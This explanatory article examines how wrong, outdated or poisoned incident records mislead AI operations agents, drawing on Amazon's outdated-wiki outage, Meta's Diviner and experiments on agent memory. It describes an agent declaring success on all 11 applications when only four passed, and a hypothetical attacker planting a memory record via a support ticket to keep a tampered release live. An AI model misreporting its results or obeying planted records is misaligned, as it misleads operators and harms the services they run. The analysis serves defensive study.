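# How wrong, outdated or planted records of past incidents mislead AI agents

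## How agents keep and reuse records of past incidents

Companies that run online services, such as payment systems or cloud storage, keep written records of past failures so that staff can repair later ones faster. Language models now do part of this repair work. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a search through a server's logs, reads the result and chooses its next step, with or without a person approving its actions. An agent that can look up an earlier repair starts with more information than one that can't. But the earlier record may give the wrong cause, describe a system that has since changed, or come from an attacker.

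### Incidents and the documents they leave

An incident is an unplanned failure or degradation of a service that someone must diagnose and repair. People first notice its symptoms, such as slow pages, a rising error count or customers abandoning the checkout. The root cause is the fault that responders record as the incident's cause. It is often several programs away from the symptoms, because programs call one another in chains and a delay in one holds up every program waiting on it.

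In their survey *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) give the example of a new release of a payment service that stores objects in memory without limit. Memory fills, the program stalls, the checkout page retries its slow calls, and the retries add enough traffic to set off an alarm. Restarting the program may help for a while, but only undoing the release removes the fault. They define a root cause as the earliest condition in the investigated chain that an operator could have acted on, so which condition counts as the root cause depends partly on how far the investigation went.

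After an incident, a careful team writes a postmortem, an account of what failed, why, and how people fixed it. A runbook (also called a playbook or troubleshooting guide) is a written procedure for diagnosing or repairing a known kind of failure. *AutoTSG* (Shetty, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) reported that Microsoft had more than 50,000 such guides and that over 60,000 engineers used them every month. Postmortems, runbooks and the notes that agents write make up an organisation's institutional memory.

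Most agents in the research literature only advise or investigate. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models. Fourteen made recommendations, six could run diagnostic queries but not change anything, and two could make changes to a system within tight limits. Commercial products offer wider powers. Microsoft says its Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent can run any action available through the command line of Azure, its cloud platform.

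### The memory cycle

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) divides an agent's memory into three operations. Formation turns the traces of a finished task into candidate records, evolution merges those records into the store or discards them, and retrieval selects some of them for a later task.

Record-keeping starts when a person or a program judges that an incident is over, and that judgement can be wrong. In *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications*, Li, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on a related task, getting 11 applications running from their source code. When the agent worked alone, it declared success every time, but only four applications passed an external load test. All 11 passed when a separate agent judged their health.

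The agent then writes a record automatically once a conversation has been inactive for 30 minutes, according to Microsoft's *Memory & Knowledge*, part of the documentation for the Azure agent. It stores the symptoms, the root cause, the steps that worked and those that didn't. Users can read these records, but the agent reuses them whether or not anyone has read them.

When a new incident arrives, the system has to find the old records that resemble it. Keyword search does this badly, since two engineers rarely describe a failure in the same words. Many systems use similarity search instead. A model converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar lists to texts with similar content. One can treat each list as an arrow and measure the angle between two of them:

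cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and the bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths. A value of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and a value near 0 means the texts have little in common. The system ranks all stored records by this number and selects the top few, often five.

Jiang, Lu and colleagues, in *How to Mitigate the Incident?* (November 2020), built a search that matches incidents to Microsoft's troubleshooting guides. It could match an alert containing the string "DatabaseSpaceUsedRule" to a guide headed "Watchdog Rule Failure: Database Space Used". On data from 18 services, it ranked the correct guide first for 80.3% of incidents and in the top five for 94.7%.

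The search compares descriptions of incidents, but the description of a new incident contains only symptoms because nobody has found the cause yet. Li and colleagues point out that incidents that look similar can have unrelated causes, and that one cause can produce different symptoms. A high similarity score is therefore a reason to look at a record, but rather weak evidence that the record applies.

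Some systems also discount old records. Agrawal and Babu (2026), in *Incident Memory*, compute

score = similarity × 2^(−age / half-life)

with a half-life of five years for facts about a system's structure, two years for its usual behaviour, 90 days for context such as team processes, and seven days for notes on a particular incident.

The selected records go into the model's input next to the live readings, and the agent acts. Hu and colleagues write the action as a = π(o, m, Q), where o is what the agent observes, m is the retrieved memory, Q is the task, and π is the agent's way of choosing an action. The expression has no term for whether m is true, but a designer can add a check. Li and colleagues require their agent to confirm that the condition described in a playbook holds in the live system before it applies the repair. Without such a check, an agent may repeat the action in the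 retrieved record, a tendency known as experience-following.

After the repair, the agent writes another record, which it can use in later incidents. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example at a large cloud provider (RCA stands for root cause analysis). At 12:07 one day, a service reported that its lookups kept failing, and the agent listed three possible causes. An engineer ruled out the first two and confirmed the third, a database synchronisation fault, with one line of feedback. At 13:00 the system stored the lessons from the case. When the failure recurred the next day, the agent ranked the right cause first and finished in under two minutes. If the engineer had confirmed the first candidate instead, the system could have put a wrong cause at the top of the next day's list.

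### Why organisations want this memory

Huang and colleagues justify their design with two Microsoft figures, both from studies of human engineers. They write that 36.2% of incidents with recorded troubleshooting guides occur at least twice, a figure from Jiang and colleagues, who examined two years of incident records from 18 Microsoft services. Jiang and colleagues' abstract has similar wording, but the body of the paper gives 36.2% as the share of guides, not incidents, that appeared at least twice in the records.

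Counting incidents instead of guides strengthens the case for memory. Suppose the 36.2% of guides that were reused covered only two incidents each. Every 100 guides would then cover 136.2 incidents, and 72.4 of those, or about 53%, would be of a repeated kind. The true share must be higher, because some guides covered hundreds of incidents. However, only 27.2% of all incidents had a recorded guide.

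Huang and colleagues also write that attaching the right guide cuts the mean time to mitigate a severity-2 incident from about 18 hours to 13. (Severity 2 is Microsoft's second-highest grade, at which the system alerts an engineer at once.) The figures come from a May 2022 paper by Shetty and colleagues, who used four months of data to compare incidents in which engineers had opened a linked guide with incidents that had no linked guide. This doesn't show that the guides saved the time, because teams write guides for familiar failures, which may be quicker to fix anyway. For the most severe incidents, the paper gives about 36 hours with a guide and 2 hours without, but describes the time with a guide as shorter, so the two numbers were presumably swapped.

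The bias can also make guides look less useful than they are. At one of the services that Jiang and colleagues studied, incidents with guides took longer, because roughly 87% of those without guides were minor and cleared up by themselves. Across the 11 services with enough guides to compare, however, incidents without a guide took about six times as long on average. *FixItFlow* (Unnikrishnan, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft incidents with associated guides were mitigated about 2.3 times faster, and Li and colleagues cite a Google estimate of a roughly threefold improvement from a good playbook. The size of the benefit is therefore quite uncertain, though nearly all the comparisons favour having a guide. Jiang and colleagues also found that engineers spent 36.3% of the mitigation time finding the right guide. Automatic retrieval could remove most of that delay.

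Experiments with agents give cleaner comparisons because researchers can give the same faults to an agent with memory and to one without. Li and colleagues found that accumulated playbooks cut resolution time by 52% on recurring faults. *The Long Game*, a SIGOPS article by the same team about an earlier version of their system, reports a 38% cut when the agent started with postmortems from a previous run. That run covered the same benchmark, which is close to the best case for any memory.

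### Wrong, stale and poisoned records

All of these gains assume that the stored record is sound. Consider a constructed example. Payments on a shopping site have slowed down, and the real cause is a bad deployment: a release that went out that morning opens a new database connection for every payment and never closes it. The agent searches its memory and finds this entry at the top of the list:

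> **Symptoms:** payments slow, checkout timing out, database connections near the limit.
> **Root cause:** database overload.
> **Fix:** restart the payments service.
> **Outcome:** response times normal after four minutes.

The entry may be a wrong record, meaning one that was false when the agent or engineer wrote it. In that case, an earlier release had the same bug, and whoever handled the incident saw a struggling database and restarted the payments service. The restart dropped the leaked connections, response times recovered, and the responder closed the case before the connections could build up again. The entry describes the symptoms, the fix and the outcome accurately but gives the wrong cause. A correct entry would have recommended rolling back the release.

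Huang and colleagues recount a real incident in which an engineer saw active database sessions fall from 391 to 52 and blamed the database. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that fixing the database had not helped. The cause was an overloaded processor in another component. The engineer recorded the corrected cause, along with a warning that session counts are unreliable on their own, and used both to solve a similar incident six days later. Without the colleague's report, the engineer might well have recorded the wrong diagnosis.

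The same entry may instead be a stale record, which was true when written but has become false because of a later change. In this case, the database really was too small for the evening rush, and a restart cleared the queue of stuck requests. The company has since moved payments to a much larger database, but nobody edited the entry, so it still matches any slowdown with the same symptoms, including today's. SIGOPS gives a similar example of a note saying that a service crashes without a certain setting. The note is useful until programmers rewrite the service so that it no longer needs the setting. An agent that still follows the note wastes time on a cause that no longer exists, or puts the old setting back.

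Or the entry may be a poisoned record, one that an attacker planted to change the agent's later behaviour. Suppose the attacker has tampered with a release and wants it to stay in production. A rollback would remove the release but a restart would not, so the attacker gets the entry into the store, perhaps through a support ticket that the agent reads while writing its notes. The agent then responds to each later slowdown with a restart, which leaves the tampered release in production.

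The entry has the same words whether it is wrong, stale or poisoned, so its similarity score is also the same. Only evidence outside the entry can distinguish the three cases. Someone would need the deployment log from the day of the original incident to show that the entry is wrong, the list of changes since then to show that it is stale, or a trustworthy account of who or what wrote it to show that it is poisoned.

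Checks on the text itself do not provide this evidence. Unnikrishnan and colleagues generate guides from past incidents and require every command to exactly match something an engineer wrote at the time. This stops a language model from inventing commands, but it would still let the payments entry through, because the engineer did type the restart command. Giving older records less weight helps with some stale ones, but a system can change the day after someone writes a note, and a newly planted entry gets full weight.

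Even people who have just tried a guide may be unable to tell whether it was always wrong or has become outdated. Shetty and colleagues sorted 428 pieces of feedback on Microsoft's guides and put 11.21% under incorrect content and 6.54% under outdated content. One of their examples of incorrect content is the comment "steps didn't work", which could equally describe a guide that used to work.

Comparing many records can reveal more than reading one. Agrawal and Babu illustrate their method with 23 resolved cases of a recurring payments slowdown. The method extracts a sequence of steps that includes rolling back the deployment. It flags restarting the service as a detour, which appears in 73% of the slow cases and wastes 12 minutes on average. But the method needs a good number of cases and depends on their "resolved" labels being right. If an agent keeps restarting the service because of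 one bad entry and marks each incident as resolved, every repetition adds support for the bad advice.

### The same log as a track record

Those "resolved" labels also make up the agent's track record, the log of past outcomes. An organisation consults this log when it sets the agent's autonomy level, which is the strongest action the agent may take without a new human decision. Microsoft recommends "graduated trust", in which the agent at first only proposes actions and later, once its users are confident in the pattern, carries them out without being asked. In June 2026 AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gave its operations agent a memory of recurring root causes. Three days later, it added a way for users to rate the agent's investigations, to track its accuracy.

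User ratings bring in outside judgement, but an organisation can also score an agent from the agent's own records. Circularity occurs when the records that guide an agent's decisions also determine how those decisions are scored. In the payments example, the entry recommends a restart and defines success as normal response times after four minutes. Each restart that meets this standard raises the agent's score, even though the bad release is still in place.

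## Reports from organisations that run such agents

In March 2026, Amazon described a real incident that began much like the fictional payments entry. An engineer had acted on advice that an AI tool drew from an old internal document.

### The outdated wiki at Amazon

On 5 March, Amazon's retail website and app failed for about six hours. Some shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts. The outage tracker Downdetector received more than 22,000 reports, and Amazon put the failure down to "a software code deployment", according to Rogelberg (2026) in *‘Proceed with caution’*, for Fortune. The Financial Times counted four high-severity incidents on the retail site in one week, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, also for Fortune.

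Amazon's retail technology teams discussed the outages at their weekly operations meeting the following Tuesday. The Financial Times had obtained internal emails and a briefing note, which referred to a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning each failure spread widely. The newspaper reported that "Gen-AI assisted changes" were among the factors.

Amazon replied in a public statement that only one of the incidents involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The company says none of the incidents involved AI-written code or affected AWS, and that it has since updated its guidance. Roytburg quotes the sentence about the wiki with "an agent" instead of "an AI tool", so it is unclear how much the software did by itself before giving the advice.

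Neither Fortune article contradicts this description of the wiki incident. The dispute is about how far AI contributed to the other outages and what Amazon did in response. The Financial Times, which had seen two versions of the briefing note, reported that someone deleted the reference to generative AI before the meeting. Amazon may have hidden an awkward finding, or a colleague may have corrected a mistaken draft. According to Roytburg, CNBC had documents in which Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon calls the claim about new approval rules false and says the newspaper has corrected some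 of its original assertions.

Press reports had also linked AI coding tools to outages at AWS. Tom's Hardware mentioned these outages alongside the retail failures, but they are separate. Amazon attributes the AWS event involving its coding tool Kiro to a misconfigured access role.

Amazon hasn't identified which retail outage the wiki advice contributed to. Roytburg's headline links the advice to the website crash, but Amazon attributed the six-hour failure to the code deployment, and its statement doesn't connect that failure to the advice. The harm from the outdated page could therefore range from a brief fault to a large share of that week's disruption.

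How the error happened is clearer than what damage it did. An engineer followed advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated page, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread. The word "inferred" could mean either that the page contained the bad instruction or that the tool drew a wrong conclusion from it. In both cases a person took the final step, and that person's involvement didn't stop the error.

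Amazon nonetheless says that the cause "was unrelated to AI", because its systems had allowed a user's error to have too broad an effect. Zhao and colleagues' definition of a root cause helps explain this, since it depends partly on how far the investigation goes. An internal record of the incident might list the cause as the outdated wiki, the engineer's failure to check the advice, or the design of systems that didn't contain the mistake. If it lists only the user's error, an agent that retrieves the record later will find no reason in it to distrust old wiki pages.

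### Meta's Diviner

Amazon's public account of the wiki incident is one sentence long. Meta has published much more about a system it designed with this kind of error in mind. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes that system, an agent that investigates failures in the infrastructure behind Meta's recommendations and rankings. The agent has assisted with several thousand incidents, several hundred of them severe. It only advises, and people decide what to repair.

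Ghosh and colleagues concluded that raw incident reports make poor memory for agents. A postmortem mixes what responders saw during the incident with what they worked out afterwards, whereas an agent facing a new incident has only the symptoms. The full postmortem also contains much irrelevant detail and can bias the agent towards the previous cause. In tests on old incidents, it can give away the answer.

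Diviner therefore reduces each reviewed incident to a short "failure signature". This covers the scope, the symptoms, the cause, the mitigation and the evidence that distinguished the cause from its rivals. The system then makes four views of the incident, each with its own embedding and its own search index:

- the context in which the service was operating
- the symptoms that responders observed
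- the cause that reviewers accepted
- the advice on mitigation and prevention

Separate indexes let Diviner compare a new incident's symptoms with past symptoms alone. If each postmortem had a single embedding, the passages about cause and repair would also affect the similarity score, even though the new incident has no known cause or repair to compare them with. A long narrative could also outweigh a short description of the symptoms. Diviner merges the matches from its indexes, filters or reorders them by facts such as the service affected, and passes a few to the model.

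A retrieved case may suggest a hypothesis or a test, but only evidence from the current incident can support a finding. In one group of Meta incidents, all involved a sudden rise in rejected requests and programs that kept crashing, but their causes included failures in other services, unusual traffic, software changes and incompatible requests. The same comparisons and checks remained useful from one incident to the next, although the affected service and the recent changes differed. A responder who assumed that the previous cause had returned could easily have been wrong.

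To apply the rule, the software stores evidence separately from the model's text and records the source, scope and time range of each observation. It treats a query that times out as no evidence, because an empty result would suggest that the symptom was absent. When the agent proposes a conclusion, a second agent checks it against the stored observations and turns any unsupported claim into a question to investigate.

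This should work well against stale records. In the payments example, checking the current database would show that it is now much larger than the old entry implies. The method seems less reliable against a wrong record, because the wrong cause and the right one may produce the same readings. An agent that checks the "database overload" theory will find the database close to its connection limit, as the entry predicts. The agent needs a test that distinguishes an overloaded database from a leaking release, and the failure signature will include one only if the original responders thought to look for it. Diviner's maintainers can narrow or retire a past case, but only after someone notices that it is misleading.

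On real incidents, Diviner identified the exact cause in 45% of scored cases and usefully narrowed the search in 60%. Its groundedness score, which measures how well its claims and reasoning steps follow from the cited evidence, averaged 80%. It did best on infrastructure, hardware and network failures, finding the exact cause in 55% of them, compared with 40% for code defects and bad deployments, 30% for memory leaks and exhausted resources, and 25% for faulty experiment rollouts. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the weak categories largely to missing evidence, such as a timeline of which users were in which experiment.

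The reference answers came from records that responders had reviewed after each incident. These gave the cause, the affected scope, the contributing factors, the timeline and, where available, the mitigation. Diviner had no access to them during the investigation. An AI judge then compared each saved investigation with the reference. To check the judge, two experts independently graded a representative sample without seeing its scores, and the team revised the grading rules based on the systematic errors this revealed.

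The scoring left out incidents without a reliable reference, so the 45% applies only to incidents that people had managed to explain, which are presumably easier for an agent too. It also treated the responders' explanation as correct. If they settled on the wrong cause, an agent would lose marks for finding the right one and gain marks for making the same mistake. In some cases the responders may have read Diviner's conclusion before they recorded their own.

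A controlled study on past incidents produced lower figures. Each version of the agent received only the information available when the alert went off, with saved tool responses where they existed.

| Setting | Exact cause | Useful direction | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real investigations | 45% | 60% | 80% |
| Controlled study, version in operation at Meta | 35% | 48% | 79% |
| Controlled study, Diviner with Codex | 31% | 47% | 74% |
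| Controlled study, Diviner with Claude | 30% | 44% | 65% |

The top row isn't directly comparable with the others. For exact cause and direction, it gives the share of cases that passed a threshold, while the controlled study reports average scores on a different set of incidents.

The study mainly aimed to compare Claude alone with Claude inside Diviner. Diviner raised the exact-cause score by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3 to 20), which implies that Claude alone scored about 19%. It also cut the average running time by 52%. Direction and groundedness did not clearly change. All of Diviner's components were added at once, including procedures written by service owners, past cases and the rules about evidence, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the past cases. It also can't show whether a badly matched case ever made an answer worse, which other researchers have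 tested directly.

Maintained knowledge may matter more than the agent itself. Incidents in which Diviner assisted took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation among teams that had written their own procedures for it, and 0 to 10% less among teams that hadn't. This comparison is observational, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may have differed in staffing and in the kinds of incident they faced.

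### How often recorded causes are wrong

Diviner's memory and its marking scheme both rely on reviewed causes, but there is no good estimate of how often such causes are wrong. A proper audit would ask engineers to reinvestigate a random sample of closed incidents without seeing the recorded cause. That is hard to do months later because, as Ghosh and colleagues point out, measurements expire, and later changes to permissions and configurations can alter what the surviving evidence means. Some incidents never get a definitive cause.

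There is better evidence that records are incomplete. Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) considered nine cloud services as sources for the public collection of incident reports they built in *CloudIR-Bench*. They dropped three (CircleCI, Notion and Alibaba Cloud) because most of their reports had too little detail about causes and repairs. They also dropped AWS because it had published only 17 reports, though these were thorough. A substantial portion of the raw reports from the five remaining services contained little more than a note that the problem was over.

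The finished collection has 950 reports, of which 911 include a root cause and 832 a mitigation. These figures don't show that 96% of all incident reports name a cause, because Tran and colleagues had already screened out reports for lacking that information. The reports were also written for customers, and companies' internal versions are presumably fuller.

A report can name a cause and still be too vague to help. One of the 950 reports covers a delay in Gmail deliveries in April 2022. It attributes the delay to a configuration change that Google engineers made to improve performance, which "adversely affected how Gmail manages traffic". The report leaves out which setting they changed and why it had that effect. An agent that read it could check for recent configuration changes, but it probably would have done so anyway.

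Tran and colleagues also measured how consistently two people could extract the cause from a report. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For summaries, causes and mitigations, kappa was 0.89 to 0.91 on reports from Azure, Google Cloud and Google Workspace, but only 0.63 to 0.64 on those from GitHub and Atlassian. GitHub and Atlassian supplied 573 of the 950 reports, so agreement was lower for more than half the collection. Even a kappa of 1 would show only that both people read a report the same way, since the engineer who wrote it could still have been wrong.

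Shetty and colleagues found that 11.21% of the feedback on Microsoft's guides concerned incorrect content, which is probably the closest thing to an error rate. But this is a share of comments, and engineers who found nothing wrong with a guide had less reason to comment. Also, the feedback was about repair instructions, which can work even when the diagnosis behind them is wrong.

### Testimony and one long project

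The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an industry body for open-source cloud software, published a practitioner's account of a day of discussions with senior reliability engineers in Bengaluru. It includes stories of agents that confidently fixed the wrong thing. The writer concludes that stale runbooks are "arguably worse than none" because people and agents act on them with confidence. The writer also warns that an agent working from fragmented information tends to make plausible mistakes, which can survive human review. The engineer at Amazon may have encountered such a mistake.

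The account doesn't identify the companies or count the failures, and the writer uses the stories to argue for a particular remedy, a single database linking code, infrastructure, live measurements and operational knowledge. Nobody at the event had made the comparison that "worse than none" implies. In the figures from Microsoft and Google, results were mostly better with a guide, but those guides were a mixture of current and outdated ones, so the claim could still be true of outdated guides alone. Testing that requires controlled experiments with outdated experience.

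*Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) reports counts from a single research project. Since January 2026, Helwig had been developing simulation software, now 633,000 lines long, with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. The agent's memory contained 389 curated files, plus searchable documents and transcripts. From 2 July to 30 August, Helwig logged every run of the hooks, small scripts that start automatically at fixed moments to save or fetch memories. Of 78,933 runs, 85 failed, 84 of them in the first three weeks.

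These were software failures, such as text-encoding errors and locked databases. A hook that promptly fetched a false note would count as a success. The system also runs 11 health checks at the start of each session, for example on whether the index is up to date and the search works. A store full of wrong conclusions could pass them all. The failure rate of about 0.1% suggests that the software runs reliably, but it doesn't measure whether the memories were true.

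The results of Helwig's review process are more relevant. At the end of each session, the system picked out decisions and dead ends from the transcript as candidates for long-term memory. The agent itself usually reviewed these, and Helwig checked its choices in batches. Of 340 candidates, only 106 entered the confirmed store, so about 69% were rejected. The rejects presumably included trivial entries as well as false ones, so this isn't an error rate either. It does suggest that an agent that saves everything automatically, as some commercial products do, will store many records that a reviewer would reject.

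Helwig also had the opposite problem. Early in the project, the model proposed building a component that already existed in three sessions in a row, even though its input included the documents describing that component each time. A rule to distrust old records would make this worse, while a rule to trust them would invite errors like the one at Amazon, so Helwig ranks the agent's sources. Running code and live output come first, followed by facts established in the current session, then documents and memory, and finally whatever the model learned in training. The agent must check a claim from an old document before building on it, but it shouldn't keep re-deriving what it has just established.

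Helwig never ran the project without the memory system for comparison, so it is unknown whether this helped. The paper is also partly a self-report by the agent, which helped build the memory system, operated it from day to day and helped draft the paper.

### Who publishes, and what goes unreported

Collecting more cases would not by itself produce a failure rate. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) drew 602 candidate reports of agent failures, attacks and vulnerabilities from 17 kinds of source, and had 487 records after merging duplicates. In 36 of them a person acted on an AI system's output, as the engineer at Amazon did, and 31 of those 36 involved real harm. These figures don't show that following AI advice goes wrong 86% of the time, because there is rarely anything to publish when an engineer follows good advice, or checks bad advice and ignores it.

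The share of records that involve real harm depends heavily on how the cases became public. Real harm occurred in 179 of 202 records of attacks observed in the wild and failures without an attacker, but in only 5 of 285 records of researchers' demonstrations and responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities. If security researchers reported more cases one year, that share would therefore fall and agents would look safer, even if the agents had not changed.

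One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records in the main analysis, and leaving it out raises the share of records involving real harm from 24% to 31%. Kumar and colleagues add that companies with mature disclosure programmes are more visible than others, and that people seldom report the safeguards that worked. They disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in how they select and classify cases.

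Similar pressures apply to the reports in this section. Amazon explained its wiki incident only after press coverage that it wanted to correct, and Meta and Helwig were describing their own systems. Failures caused by bad records are also easy to miss. If an agent spends twenty minutes on a cause that no longer exists, the postmortem may show only a slow repair. Public cases therefore probably understate how often old records mislead agents. They may also make the typical damage look worse than it is, because minor cases attract less attention.

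Amazon's case is described well enough to show that an outdated page can lead to a failure when an AI tool draws on it and an engineer trusts the result. Estimating how often this happens would also require knowing how many times engineers followed the same tool's advice without trouble, and Amazon's statement doesn't include that figure.

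## Experiments with wrong or ill-matched past cases

When researchers stage an incident, they know its true cause, so they can count how often old records helped and how often they misled. Li and colleagues ran such an experiment on the Self-Defining Operator (SDO), their playbook-writing agent, and compared it with three other ways of handling past cases.

### Four memory designs on 200 incidents

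Li and colleagues started from SREGym, a benchmark of 90 faults for testing repair agents, such as misconfigured services and broken dependencies. They turned the faults into templates, varied details such as the affected service or the port number, and combined one or more faults into each incident. This gave them a fixed sequence of 200 incidents spread over four applications. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 went through the sequence with each of four designs:

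- no memory of earlier incidents
- raw histories with similarity search, where the system stored the agent's full working and a short summary after each incident, then retrieved the five histories with the most similar summaries
- raw histories chosen by the agent, which read the summaries itself and opened the ones it judged relevant
- SDO's playbooks and detectors (a detector is a small program that checks the live system for one condition, such as a missing configuration file, and names the playbooks that may apply)

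| Memory design | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 72.3% | 78.2% | 62.7% |
| Raw histories, similarity search | 65.3% | 76.6% | 59.4% |
| Raw histories, chosen by the agent | 43.4% | 63.3% | 31.8% |
| Playbooks and detectors | 75.3% | 80.9% | 65.4% |

Raw histories did not improve accuracy, and the agent that chose its own histories solved about half as many incidents as the agent with no memory.

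The smaller gaps in the last column may be chance. Li and colleagues give no margins of error, but one can estimate them by treating the incidents as independent trials. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n incidents, the standard error of the difference is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

With rates of 62.7% and 59.4% and n = 200, the standard error of the difference is about 4.9 percentage points, so a difference of 9 points could be noise. The 3-point loss from similarity search and the 3-point gain from playbooks are well inside that range. This estimate is crude. All four designs faced the same incidents, which should make the comparison more precise, but an early success or failure could affect later ones through the memory, which makes it less precise. The percentages also don't match whole numbers of incidents out of 200 (62.7% would be 125.4), so the true denominators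 are unclear. The 31-point loss is much too large for any of this to explain, though it comes from one model and one sequence of incidents.

In a follow-up on 30 incidents with familiar causes, SDO solved 18 (60%) with its memory frozen after 50 training incidents, and the agent without memory solved 19 (63.3%). The playbooks made repairs faster (the 52% cut mentioned earlier comes from this test), but there is no good evidence that they made repairs more accurate.

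### Same symptoms, different cause

Similarity search compares symptoms, so it sometimes retrieved incidents with a different cause, as in the payments example. Li and colleagues add that near-duplicate histories accumulated as the store grew, which left less variety among the five results. The loss may have been small because the agent often ignored a retrieved summary that clearly didn't fit the live system and investigated from scratch.

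A separate test of retrieval used the playbooks that SDO had written, labelled by which test incidents they applied to. Similarity search found 40% of the relevant playbooks, and only 8% of what it returned was relevant. An agent that read through the playbooks found 77%, and 53% of its choices were relevant, but it took a median of eight minutes. Detectors found 73%, with 48% relevant, in about 11 seconds. Similarity search would probably do better on raw histories, because playbooks use general terms and share few words with a concrete incident.

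Even the better methods returned about as many irrelevant playbooks as relevant ones, so the agent had to discard the irrelevant ones. It seems able to do this when it checks a playbook's condition before acting. In another set of 30 incidents, no playbook was relevant, but in nine of them the detectors still suggested one. Li and colleagues report that the agent inspected and discarded these suggestions, though it processed 17.7% more text at the median. It solved 56.7% of the incidents with or without memory. Nine cases is a small sample, and an agent that followed one in five bad suggestions would still have a 13% chance of discarding all nine.

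### Anchoring on an early match

The agent that chose its own histories had no such routine. Li and colleagues saw an anchoring effect in its logs. Once an early history looked relevant, the agent spent disproportionate effort on that history's explanation, even when later evidence suggested a different cause. In the payments example, it would keep examining the database after the deployment log had pointed to the morning's release.

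The study didn't measure how much of the loss came from anchoring. The agent also had to read an ever-longer list of summaries, and it often sent out helper agents that repeated one another's checks, so the volume of text may have caused some of the loss. The errors do suggest a problem with diagnosis in particular, because correct diagnoses fell by 29 points compared with no memory, while successful repairs fell by only 15.

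The store probably got worse too. Both raw-history designs saved every incident, solved or not, and the agent that chose its own histories failed to give a full and correct diagnosis in 57% of them. By the end, more than half of the records in its store would have contained a wrong or incomplete explanation. Li and colleagues don't analyse this, but their experiment therefore mixes correct records that don't fit the new case with records that were wrong from the start.

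A successful repair doesn't guarantee a sound record either. The agent fixed 15.5% of incidents without fully explaining them when it had no memory, 15.5% when it had playbooks, and 31.5% when it chose its own histories. These figures are the table's repair column minus its last column, which counts incidents with both a correct diagnosis and a successful repair. Anyone who checked only whether service had recovered would have filed these cases as successes with a wrong or incomplete cause.

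### Experience-following

The effect of a bad record is easier to isolate in simpler tasks. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path over the next few seconds, and one identified network attacks from traffic data. Each memory record contained a past task and the agent's answer. For each new task, the agent received one to four similar records as examples.

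The more closely a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more closely the agent's answer resembled the retrieved answer. Xiong and colleagues called this experience-following. The correlation doesn't prove that the agent was copying, since similar tasks often have similar correct answers. A test on the driving agent gives stronger evidence. They kept the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's past answers with the correct paths, and performance improved immediately. The agent must therefore have been picking up errors from its examples.

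If the system also stores the new answer, the error becomes an example for later tasks, which is called error propagation. When the driving agent stored every answer, or every answer a language model had approved, it fell further and further behind the version with corrected examples.

Xiong and colleagues also deliberately added random noise to the paths in the driving agent's starting records, then ran the agent on 500 tasks. Its success rate dropped quickly even when it couldn't store anything new, which is direct evidence that false records can harm an agent without further errors building up. But the noise shifted the stored paths in random directions, whereas a wrong root cause is a specific and plausible mistake, which an agent may find harder to notice.

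The choice of what to store made a large difference:

| Rule for adding records | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing to the starting set | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add what a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Add what agrees with the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing for two of the agents and made no real difference to the third. The last rule, which stands in for a careful human reviewer, did best throughout. For the driving agent, approval by a language model did no better than leaving the memory unchanged. An organisation reviewing real incidents seldom has a known answer to compare with, so its results would probably fall between the last two rows.

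Deleting records helped under similar conditions. The most accurate rule overall removed a record after repeated poor results. If the agent has retrieved a record f times, and Φ₁ to Φ_f are the scores of the tasks it was used for, the system deletes the record when

(Φ₁ + … + Φ_f) / f ≤ β and f > n

Here β is the lowest acceptable average, and n, usually about 5, prevents a record from being deleted after one or two bad results. With scores based on known answers, the rule raised the hospital agent from 38.9% to 42.7% and the network agent from 63.3% to 67.7%. Xiong and colleagues attribute the gain to removing records that look similar to a new task but are poor guides to it. When a language model did the scoring, the same rule lowered the network agent from 60.7% to 53.1%, presumably because the model rejected good records.

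This rule suits incident response poorly because it acts only after a bad record has been used about five times, and each of those uses is a failure in a live incident. A simpler rule deletes any record that the agent has rarely or never retrieved over a recent period. It cut every store by more than half and usually lowered performance by less than two percentage points. But Li and colleagues reject deleting records for disuse in SDO, because a playbook that applies once a year may be the one that an agent couldn't work out from scratch.

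### Faulty rules that return after deletion

Many agents store general lessons instead of whole cases, and deleting a bad lesson may not get rid of it. Suppose an agent has learned from the payments entry to restart the service whenever database connections run high, and follows this rule in ten later incidents. An engineer then deletes the rule. The logs of those ten incidents remain, and each shows response times recovering after the agent restarts the service. The next time the agent summarises its logs, it may well write the same rule again.

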